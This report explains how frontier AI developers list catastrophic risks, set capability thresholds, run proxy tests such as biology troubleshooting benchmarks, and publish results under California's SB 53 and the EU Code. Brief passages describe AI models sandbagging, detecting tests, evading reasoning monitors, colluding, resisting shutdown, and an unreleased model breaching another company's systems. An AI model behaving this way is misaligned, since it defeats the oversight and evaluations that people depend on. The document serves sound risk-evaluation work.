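# Testing frontier AI models against a list of catastrophic risks and publishing the results

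## What it means to test a model against a list of catastrophic risks

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for a few abilities that could contribute to mass death or very large damage. Nearly every company's list includes help with making biological weapons, and most also include large cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A company fixes its list in advance, decides what level of ability would call for stronger protection, tests the model, and publishes a summary of the results when it releases the model. The practice began voluntarily in 2023, and California law has required parts of it since 1 January 2026.

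### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) adds that the model should also differ from existing ones in scale, design or mix of abilities, because researchers understand novel models less well. A model stops being a frontier model when more capable ones overtake it, though it keeps the same abilities.

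A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage, but there is no agreed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars of damage, from one incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the equivalent term "severe harm" to mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical threshold. It uses the phrase in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example, and Anthropic addresses California's definition in separate documents. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore be a catastrophe under California law but fall well short of OpenAI's threshold. A claim that a model poses no catastrophic risk is hard to interpret without knowing which definition its author meant.

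A risk category is one named entry on a developer's list, such as cyber offence. Developers draw the boundaries between categories partly for convenience. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that its categories would probably interact, and that it had grouped risks partly to keep the list short.

The list is part of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which catastrophic risks it tests for and what it does about the results. Companies give these policies different names (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework), but they are the same kind of document. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of them.

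A developer publishes a system card with a particular model to report its safety tests and their results, whereas the framework contains the developer's promises about models in general. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it considers its deployed models together and argues for a conclusion about the overall level of risk.

### The chain from category to summary

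Eight steps lead from an entry on the list to a published result. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes all eight, so its biological category can serve as an example.

1. Category. OpenAI puts biological and chemical capabilities on its list. At this point the staff have a field to search for dangers and nothing yet to measure.

2. Threat model. This is a step-by-step account of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe: who acts, what they lack, and what the model supplies. Suppose someone with basic scientific training wants to make a known pathogen and lacks the practical skill to get laboratory procedures to work. If the model could supply that skill, the skill is what the next step has to describe.

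3. Capability threshold. OpenAI describes in words the ability that would require stronger safeguards. Here it is meaningful help that lets a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. Test designers now have a claim that evidence could support or undermine.

4. Test. Nobody can check the claim directly, since that would mean helping a novice build a weapon. Test designers write proxy tests instead, which are safe tests of abilities that stand in for the dangerous one. OpenAI's cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and include questions about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. The designers also choose an indicative threshold before the test runs: a score that would count as a sign, though not proof, that the model has reached the capability threshold.

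5. Score. Testers run the model and try to get its best performance out of it, an effort known as elicitation. They compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that should affect how colleagues interpret them.

6. Verdict. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The committee weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a score above the indicative threshold does not settle the matter. A finding that the model has crossed brings a set of required protections with it.

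7. Safeguards. Staff list the ways in which the harm could come about in the planned release, match each with a protection such as refusals, monitoring or restricted access, and measure how well each protection works. Their Safeguards Report ends with an assessment of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. The committee then makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides.

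8. Published summary. OpenAI undertakes to publish the scope of the testing, the evaluations for each category and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond a threshold, the company adds information about the safeguards. It may shorten or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

Mistakes made early in this chain are hard to catch later. If the threat modellers overlook a route to catastrophe, the test designers will write no test for it, the score will look fine, and the committee will have no reason to ask for more. Shevlane and colleagues counted unknown threat models among the main limits of the approach. The step from proxy test to capability threshold is also unreliable, because a model can do well on questions about laboratory work without being much use to a novice in a laboratory, or could do badly on them and still be useful.

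Not all companies build the chain the same way. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, and noted that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Their thresholds are therefore almost the same thing as test scores. This makes the verdict easier for an outsider to check, but it requires a lot of trust in the benchmark.

The work also doesn't always proceed in strict order. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its highest threshold for cyber ability, labelled "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), before reaching a final verdict the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and kept many tasks paused until they could move to more secure systems. It had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, in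 response to both this evidence and a security incident. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards let through

In a system card, "the model is safe in this category" could be any of three claims. The first is about capability, and means that the model is unable to do the dangerous thing. The second is about propensity, and means that the model is able to do it but shows no tendency to do it unprompted. The third is about safeguarded risk, and means that the model would help a determined user if it had no safeguards, but that refusals and monitoring guard against this.

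Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing whether a model has dangerous abilities (capability) and, separately, whether it is disposed to use them harmfully (propensity). They called the second kind of test alignment evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes findings on capability, propensity and the safeguards that companies use against misuse. Reading only one of these findings would give a badly skewed picture. On capability, success rates on the institute's tests of self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. On propensity, the institute had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. When its experts attacked the safeguards, they found weaknesses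 in every system they tested, although the effort needed differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

The three also call for different kinds of evidence. One clear success shows that a model has an ability, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, so OpenAI treats any single measurement of capability as a lower bound. Propensity is harder to test because the developer wants to know that the model will behave well in every setting that matters, including ones nobody thought to simulate. A model that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only in the test. Shevlane and colleagues expected propensity evaluations to be the most difficult to build. Safeguard testing measures how much skill and time an attacker needs, which changes as attackers learn.

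A model's safeguards and propensities can also distort tests of its capabilities. If testers put dangerous questions to the version that the public will use, and it refuses to answer, the low score reflects a safeguard and reveals little about ability. OpenAI therefore tests capability on a version that almost never refuses. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test, is a harder problem because the propensity to underperform hides a capability, and changing the refusals won't fix it. The UK institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when testers prompted them to.

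Of the three, Shevlane and colleagues started from capability. Their cautious rule was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that the model itself is misaligned. One good reason to start there is that a model can be stolen, and a company's monitoring of its own website can't stop misuse of a copy someone else holds. But the rule is little help in judging the risk from a model that is capable, well guarded and already in wide use, and more and more models fit that description. In April 2025 OpenAI could still write that its models' own limitations had made them safe to release in the categories it tracked, but for Astra it had to base its argument on safeguards.

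### From research proposal to legal duty

ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-replication before their wider release. In May 2023, after those tests, Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities proposed making such testing a routine input to decisions about training and release, and argued that developers should report the results to outsiders. At the time, very few tests covered catastrophic harms.

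Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its own, which introduced a scorecard. OpenAI would rate the risk in each of four categories as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards, and would release only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards. The scorecard in that document was a template with invented ratings, though people sometimes mistake it for results. In 2025, OpenAI replaced the scorecard with the separate reports on capabilities and safeguards.

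At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers that had no framework yet were to publish one before the next summit, in France. By December 2025, four more companies had joined, and twelve of the twenty had published frameworks.

Legal requirements came next. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers must now publish a framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model before making it available. They can be fined up to $1 million for violating their own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025)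 notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that also requires a framework. By May 2026, the legal requirements and voluntary commitments differed enough that OpenAI (2026) published a second framework for California and the EU alongside its original one.

While the legal duties grew, at least one developer loosened a voluntary promise. Anthropic had earlier committed to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it divided its policy into plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do and recommendations for the whole industry that it cannot promise to follow alone. It reasoned that if careful developers stop and others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. *Anthropic's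 RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than commitments a company will not keep. That seems right, but a law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less.

### Who reads the summaries

Regulators want to know whether a developer kept the commitments in its framework, and whether the risk is tolerable at all. They can draw on more than the public version. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) notes that developers must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services.

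Customers who build products on a model have a narrower interest. Stelling and colleagues observe that these customers can inherit operational and legal risks from the developer. A bank choosing a model cares how the released version behaves with its safeguards on, and much less about what a version without refusals could do in a laboratory.

Researchers want to know which version of the model the testers used, how hard they tried, and what the model failed at, so they can criticise the verdict or build a better test. Shevlane and colleagues hoped that developers would share risk assessments before release, when outsiders' comments could still make a difference.

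Rival developers read the summaries too. Dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, so a competitor can infer from the scores that it is falling behind and cut safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers could limit this by telling each other promptly about alignment problems, while reporting dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold. A rival may also use another company's system card as evidence when deciding how much protection is enough. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its own requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI can confirm the facts, announces the change, stays more protective than the other company and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic has made some of its commitments depend on what competitors do.

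## Choosing which risks go on the list

The choice of risk categories deserves as much scrutiny as the tests do, because developers don't test for risks they leave off their lists.

OpenAI's staff choose the risks on its list by judgement, without a scoring formula, in what the company calls a holistic risk assessment. They draw on the company's own research, on laws, and on academics, independent experts, the US government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. If they decide that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, they can make it a tracked category, which OpenAI tests for at every release its framework covers, or a research category, which it studies without setting thresholds. A capability has to meet five criteria to be tracked.

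### The five criteria

The criteria date from April 2025, and OpenAI adapted them in part from Meta's safety framework. Two risks can illustrate how they apply. The first, which OpenAI tracks, is that a novice uses a model to make a known pathogen. The second is that a government uses a model to run a covert campaign to swing a foreign election. This risk fell under persuasion, a category OpenAI also dropped in April 2025. OpenAI hasn't published an assessment of either risk against each criterion, so readers have to infer most of its reasoning from its threat models and some brief explanations.

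A risk is *plausible* if somebody can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables. OpenAI sets no minimum probability for the pathway, so this criterion is easy to meet. In the novice's case, the model supplies the practical laboratory skill. In the election campaign, the model writes messages tailored to thousands of people and runs the fake accounts that post them. This could change votes, but somebody would still have to show how the changed votes lead to a catastrophe.

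To be *measurable*, a risk needs tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm. Most of the difficulty is in finding capabilities that track it closely enough. Questions about failed laboratory procedures test a skill that the novice lacks, though they are an imperfect guide to what the novice could do. For the election, testers can measure how far a conversation with a model moves someone's stated opinion. This may not predict the result of an election well, because the result also depends on how many people the campaign reaches, whether they trust it, and what the other side does.

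The next criterion is that the risk be *severe*, meaning that some plausible threat model in the area has to reach OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A contagious pathogen could do this. Swinging an election kills nobody by itself, so getting to thousands of deaths requires further assumptions about what the winner does in office. OpenAI's definition was looser in 2023, when it covered the severe harm or death of "many individuals" without saying how many.

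A risk is *net new* if people could not bring about the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI's example of a baseline is the tools of 2021. The outcome includes its scale, its cost and who causes it, so whether a risk qualifies can depend on how it is described. State laboratories could make dangerous pathogens long before 2021, so the risk is net new only if it is described more narrowly, for example as novices making them. Governments also ran influence campaigns on elections well before 2021, but they needed large staffs to do it, so interference at a hundredth of the cost would be net new even though "foreign interference" would not.

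The fixed date also helps developers account for small additions that accumulate across models. If they compared each model with what was available the year before, each might add too little to count as new, however large the total became.

Last, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it immediately or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has occurred. Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release. An influence campaign probably fails this criterion, as well as the one for severity. It builds over months, which gives platforms time to remove accounts and journalists time to expose it, and voters usually get another election. I expect this criterion to hold up worst over time if applied mechanically, because a slow harm can also become irreversible if nobody notices it in time.

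OpenAI put AI self-improvement on its list, although its route to severe harm is indirect. OpenAI called it a distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, because AI research could speed up in ways that are hard to track. Faster research wouldn't kill anyone directly, but new dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than the company could find and guard against them. OpenAI therefore accepts some threat models in which the deaths come several steps later, which makes the severity test less strict than it looks.

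### Tracked and research categories

OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has five research categories:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging covers both the ability and the tendency to perform differently in a test than in real use.
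- Autonomous replication and adaptation means surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers, colluding with other models that are meant to monitor it, and planting weaknesses in safety code.
- Nuclear and radiological capabilities complete the list.

A capability can end up in this group because it needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because it could weaken the safeguards that OpenAI relies on in its tracked categories, even though it causes no direct harm.

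OpenAI's 2023 framework had a single category called model autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI split it into three categories. It tracked self-improvement but moved long-range autonomy and replication to research because their threat models were not mature enough. The UK AI Security Institute already had some tests for replication, but OpenAI lacked a convincing account of how a model that copies itself would cause severe harm. OpenAI also defined replication narrowly, excluding any case in which the model uses a tracked capability, so a model that hacks its way onto other computers counts under cybersecurity.

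OpenAI's tracked categories have thresholds, tests and required protections. For its research categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, improve measurement and publish summaries "where feasible", and its Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings from time to time.

Research categories, such as long-range autonomy, can still affect a release. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI proposes requiring a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully whenever a model reaches a threshold in any tracked category. The safeguards must also withstand any ability to undermine them that testers have found in the model. These conditions now apply to OpenAI's newest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card for two models released in November, quotes the company's verdicts that both models met its highest threshold for cybersecurity and the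 lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to meet the lower threshold for self-improvement.

### How the lists compare

Other developers sort the risks differently. Anthropic's February 2026 policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for automated research, and for models with the opportunity to commit high-stakes sabotage. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, published a framework in July 2025, along with a report on tests of many developers' models across seven risk areas.

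One of the two legal lists is in California's SB 53, which names the kinds of model behaviour that can count towards a catastrophic risk. The other, in the EU Code of Practice, names four risks that every signatory must assess.

| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory (July 2025) | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
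| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No threshold | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Yes | Yes | If the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named | As a source of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Research only | As sabotage | As misalignment | As deception, self-replication and collusion | As evading control | Yes |
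| Manipulation | Removed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Much of the variation comes from different definitions of harm. California counts only harm from a single incident, which excludes a campaign that slowly distorts public opinion. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so its definition easily covers manipulation.

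All four developers include automated AI research on their lists, but it is not a separate category on either legal list. Developers can observe it directly in their own work. It is awkward for legislators to define as a catastrophe because the harm would come through some other category.

California's definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack might therefore fall outside the definition, although human attackers are central to OpenAI's own cyber threat model. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its main policy, but it covers cyber offence in the separate document it wrote to comply with California law.

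The Shanghai laboratory's list is among the broadest and is the only one of the six to name collusion between AI systems as a separate area. But the laboratory was largely testing other organisations' models, so adding a risk did not commit it to withholding a model. Adding a risk is a bigger commitment for a developer, because the release of its own model may then depend on the result.

The laws have also left OpenAI with two lists of its own. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document for California and the EU, covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI said its original Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The newer framework makes manipulation and loss of control full categories, although the original either excludes them or leaves them to research. It also moves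 self-improvement, a separate category in the original, into loss of control. A claim that OpenAI "covers" a risk may therefore be true of only one of the two documents.

### The dispute over manipulation

Persuasion was one of OpenAI's four original risk categories. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the company rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, by a narrow margin, and its risk in the other three categories as low. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list eight months later.

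OpenAI gave several reasons for leaving persuasion off its list. It said that persuasion risks do not meet its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where an image or video came from, and it supported state bills on that subject. Finally, it had other ways to deal with misuse. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned persuasion to the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, to a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and to investigations of influence operations. Those investigations have continued, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page has an October 2026 report on disrupting what the company calls AI-enabled "false front" operations.

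In the following months, others did the opposite. The EU Code, published in July 2025, made harmful manipulation one of its four mandatory risks. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

OpenAI's 2026 legal framework includes manipulation, a category the company had removed from its own list a year earlier. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. For the other three categories, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and describes tiers of rising capability. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", because it is still in the early stages of working out an assessment and has no such tiers. It argues that monitoring after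 release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand.

There is a good case for monitoring, because a single persuasive message looks the same whether it comes from a charity or a foreign intelligence service. A refusal rule strict enough to stop the intelligence service would also stop the charity. The pattern across accounts reveals the operation, including who is behind them, how many there are, and whether they are made to look unrelated, but a laboratory test of one conversation can't show that pattern.

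Critics can reply that this is a good reason to add monitoring but a weak reason to leave out the test. OpenAI uses both in its other categories; for example, it monitors for attempts to make biological weapons and also tests what its models know about biology. Monitoring also starts only once people are using the model, and it doesn't cover stolen copies. A test before release could at least show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, while the company can still restrict access.

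The severity argument is also weaker than it looks. An ordinary influence campaign is unlikely to kill thousands of people, but a model that manipulates a few officials during a military crisis might. The EU Code covers the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. OpenAI already accepts indirect harm in the case of self-improvement. It also recognises that persuasion can contribute to other catastrophes, since its definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information).

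On balance, OpenAI had reasonable grounds for deciding that mass political persuasion fell below the level of severity it had set for its list, which includes biological weapons. Its case for no longer measuring persuasion was weaker. No existing test predicts a model's effect on an election, but a developer could keep measuring persuasion as a research category, with no threshold, and publish the trend. That would take little effort and would give outsiders evidence for checking OpenAI's claim that monitoring is enough.

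### Why nuclear weapons are often listed but barely tested

Lists usually include nuclear and radiological risks as part of "CBRN", a standard abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Both legal lists include all four, but testing covers them far less evenly.

When OpenAI moved nuclear risks to its research group in 2025, it explained that basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to make a working nuclear weapon is extensive and classified. A company can't write a good test without knowing the correct answers, and the law restricts who may know them. Even a good test would leave out the largest obstacles, which are obtaining fissile material and specialised equipment that a model can't supply.

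The risk from nuclear weapons is severe but hard to measure, and it is less plausible that a chatbot would help someone build a bomb than that it would help someone make a pathogen. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are much easier to make and would probably kill far fewer people. One that contaminated a city centre could plausibly cause enough damage to exceed California's billion-dollar threshold while remaining well below OpenAI's.

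The label can mean little in practice. OpenAI's legal framework has a category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. The company says it puts biological tests first because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones, and that it will keep working on threat models for radiological and nuclear weapons. In the meantime, it checks whether its models refuse dangerous questions about weapons, which tests a safeguard but doesn't measure what the models are capable of.

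Governments can do some of the testing that companies can't. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it did not run nuclear or radiological evaluations itself. It relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff have access to classified information, and did not publish the results. This is probably the best arrangement available, but the public knows only that the risk is on the list and can't tell whether the results were reassuring or worrying.

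### Does requiring measurement drop the wrong risks?

OpenAI's measurability criterion could exclude the risks that are hardest to measure, which may be among the most dangerous. It could also let a company avoid an inconvenient category by never building a test for it. Meta's criteria, which OpenAI drew on, included close equivalents of OpenAI's other four but did not require a risk to be measurable.

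The record since 2025 supports this objection only in part. The clearest example is nuclear risk, which OpenAI stopped tracking because it couldn't study the risk properly. Its stated problem with replication and long-range autonomy was the threat model, and with persuasion it was severity. Difficulty with measurement may have influenced all of these decisions, but it doesn't explain the list by itself.

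The objection is much stronger for sandbagging and undermining safeguards, because they affect the tests in every other category. According to the system card that Mowshowitz reviewed, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI published these measurements in the card's alignment section, outside the assessment of tracked categories, and there is no threshold for how much of this behaviour would be too much.

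One argument for the criterion is that tracking a category without a sound test can itself do harm. The committee would have to reach a verdict with nothing to base it on, and readers might mistake a guess of "threshold not reached" for a finding. Putting the risk in a research category at least makes it clear that no sound test exists yet.

When a developer can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it can presume the worst. OpenAI already does this within its tracked categories, where it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. For sandbagging, it proposes assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's real abilities. A developer could extend the same rule to a risk that has no good test by listing the risk, admitting that the test is missing, and requiring protections once the model's general abilities reach some level.

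The drawback is that developers would sometimes build safeguards against dangers that don't exist. The plausibility and severity criteria would limit this, because a risk would still need a credible pathway to a very large harm to be listed. Difficulty measuring a risk is a poor reason to leave it off the list, though it should affect how a developer handles the risk.

### Revising the list

Lists go out of date as models improve and as incidents expose threats nobody had planned for. OpenAI says it reviews its tracked categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant. In April 2025 it had no models at its Critical threshold and expected to update the framework before it had one.

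On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework and that it needed an approach that went beyond the current one. Eleven days earlier, it had found that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. By then, an unreleased OpenAI model had also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that the company had once only imagined. Axios dated most of the document to 2023, although the current list of categories is from 2025.

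OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by early December. Its safety news from 7 October to 9 November included an updated Model Spec and several system cards, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still had the same three tracked categories. The next day OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers containing models during research, monitoring them during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. The company had said the rewrite would bring together similar topics, so the post may be a preview of it.

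In August, OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to connect its safeguards across training and deployment. It did not say it would add or remove any category. But some of its practice has already changed in a way that fits the existing list poorly. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. It also wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These rules depend on a model's general capability and apply whether or not anyone has found a danger in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement.

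The main question for OpenAI's new list is whether loss of control should become a tracked category. The company's legal framework already treats it as one and divides it into tiers, though most of them are labeled exploratory. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and replication to its research group in 2025 because their threat models were immature. That reason is harder to defend after a year in which one of its own models broke into another company's systems.

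## Turning a risk category into tests with thresholds

To turn a risk category into a test, developers have to decide where an attacker is most likely to fail without help, which questions would reveal whether a model supplies that help, and what score should cause alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers these decisions for biology in enough detail to follow each one. OpenAI published it on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of November's GPT-6.2 Astra.

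### From a threat to a bottleneck

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each tracked category. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented kind of danger. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development too. The High threshold for biology refers to novices, defined as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject.

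Such a person would manage some steps and fail at others. Threat modellers look for the bottleneck, the step where an attempt is most likely to fail without help, because a model that helps only with the easy steps barely increases the danger. OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks is laboratory skill, above all tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and rarely write down, and troubleshooting failed procedures. The choice of tests depends on this hypothesis.

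OpenAI's threat modellers considered the whole route to an attack, and how the bottlenecks differ between lone attackers, organised groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents. They wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different actor. They showed these to selected outsiders but did not publish them, because the details could help an attacker. One published conclusion is that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across several steps, which is a good reason to test whether a model can diagnose a failed experiment as well as recall facts. Other outsiders can examine the tests but not the scenarios, which makes it harder for them to judge whether the tests cover the right steps.

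### Four tests of laboratory skill

OpenAI runs four tests on this bottleneck. All four are written tests, so the model never has to carry out a procedure.

The virology test comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists wrote and reviewed the test's 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten, which helps explain why even experts score low.

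For ProtocolQA Open-Ended, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse and removed the answer choices. Each question contains a glaring error in a commonly published protocol and describes the result of following it. The model has to write how to fix the procedure.

OpenAI built the tacit knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. It has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions cover matters obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure. Nobody has published them, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

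For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed outcome.

| Test | Questions | Basis of the threshold | Indicative threshold | Astra's raw score |
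|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.36% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Expert consensus | 80% | 63.33% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% |

Astra's raw scores exceed two of the four thresholds. OpenAI counts three because it also calculates scores that treat refusals as correct answers, and the tacit knowledge score exceeds its threshold when calculated that way.

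On the two open-ended tests, Astra fell well short of the threshold for ProtocolQA, where the protocols are well known and the errors glaring, but exceeded the threshold for TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI designed to be further from published material. Astra's raw scores are only seven points apart, but the thresholds are almost 18 points apart because the human experts found ProtocolQA much easier. Whether a model "passes" can therefore depend as much on the experts who took the test as on the model.

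### Where the thresholds come from

OpenAI set three of the four thresholds at the 80th percentile of scores from scientists who took the test, the score that about four in five of them did not beat. OpenAI presumably reasoned that a model that troubleshoots better than most experts could stand in for the expert a novice doesn't have. It doesn't explain why it chose the 80th percentile, and no calculation connects that score to the capability threshold. The test threshold is too high if a novice could succeed with help from an average expert, and too low if a novice would fail even with an excellent expert answering questions.

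Anthropic uses the same virology test but sets its threshold at the experts' average, 22.1%. A model that scored 25% would have exceeded Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference no longer matters much in practice, because Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 (58%) are far above both thresholds.

The virology threshold is the best supported of the four. OpenAI takes it from SecureBio's study of 36 virologists, in which the 78th percentile score was 30.8%. It rounds this to 31% and uses it as an estimate of the 80th percentile. But only seven or eight of the virologists scored higher, so the estimate is imprecise. If the 36 were a random sample of virologists, a 95% range for the true 80th percentile would run from about the thirteenth-highest score to the third-highest.

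The 12 scientists behind TroubleshootingBench are a much weaker basis for a threshold, because two or three people's scores largely determine it. In a random sample of 12, there is a 7% chance (0.8 to the twelfth power) that every score falls below the true 80th percentile, which is the correct threshold. For the 19 scientists who took ProtocolQA, the chance is between 1% and 2%.

By contrast, OpenAI describes the 80% threshold for tacit knowledge as a consensus baseline that treats the most common expert response to each question as correct. This probably means that the experts' most common answer was right on 80% of the questions. A group's most common answer tends to be better than a typical member's, so this would be a demanding standard. OpenAI doesn't say how many experts took part. The test has only 60 questions, so the threshold is 48 correct answers, and Astra gave 38.

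These weaknesses matter a great deal when a score is close to the threshold, because a different dozen scientists could have changed the result. Astra exceeded the virology threshold by almost 25 points, so they matter little in that case.

### Setting a threshold for the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology if it meets either of two conditions. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by US health authorities. Or, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

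OpenAI believes the bottlenecks at this level include coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens. As proxies for these abilities, it uses tests in which a model predicts the results of completed laboratory experiments, mostly unpublished ones.

| What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy package | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
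| How small changes to a human protein affect its function | Variation explained (R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Measurements of virus–host interaction | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
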